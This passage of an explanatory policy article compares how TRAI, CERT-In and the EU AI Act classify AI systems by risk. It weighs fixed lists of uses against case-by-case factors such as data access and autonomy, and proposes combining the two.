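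An operator could not convert directly between TRAI's and CERT-In's classifications. TRAI's high class might correspond to either of CERT-In's upper tiers, and TRAI's reported criteria do not include autonomy or reversibility. A routine chatbot might be low risk for TRAI because the network runs without it, but CERT-In's data factor could raise its tier if it can also open the call records of 100 million customers.

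Operators do not have to do any of this yet. TRAI accepted comments until 27 November, and EconoTimes reports that the draft sets no date for a final decision.

### A list of uses or a set of factors

The EU uses factors much like CERT-In's, but at an earlier stage. Before the Commission adds a use to the high-risk list, Article 7 of the Act requires it to consider, among other things, how severe the harm could be, how autonomously the system acts, what data it processes and how easily people can reverse the outcome. European officials weigh these factors once for a whole kind of use, while under CERT-In's scheme someone apparently has to weigh them for every system.

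The EU's classification is easier to predict. A company can read the list before it writes any code and see that a credit model will be high-risk. A competitor with the same product will get the same answer, so neither can win customers by rating its own product as lower risk. An authority can also more easily prove that a company chose the wrong class.

But a list can miss unforeseen uses. The AI Act's first bans, which took effect in February 2025, did not include apps that create fake nude images of real people. The EU had to amend the law to ban them, and that ban began 22 months after the others. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas. The agent that pays invoices would probably need a new area, which only an amendment to the Act could create.

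Lists can also include too much, as with the college that marks 40 exams. The EU's exemption for minor work is meant to solve this, but it requires some of the judgement that a list avoids. Two lawyers could easily disagree about whether a program that highlights passages in CVs only prepares them for a recruiter or influences who gets the job.

CERT-In's factors cover the invoice agent from its first day, and they can reflect a new permission or database. The drawback is that assessors will disagree. If two assessors score a system independently and have an 80% chance of agreeing on each of the four factors, they will agree on all four only 41% of the time. Many of these differences would not change the tier, but some would, and the auditee would prefer the assessor who gives lower scores.

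CERT-In could combine the two methods by publishing a short list of uses, such as hospital triage and consumer lending, that belong in the upper tiers unless the organisation can justify a lower tier to the auditor. The factors would decide the tier of everything else. Companies might treat the list as complete and put every unlisted system in the low tier, so auditors would have to look hardest at those systems.
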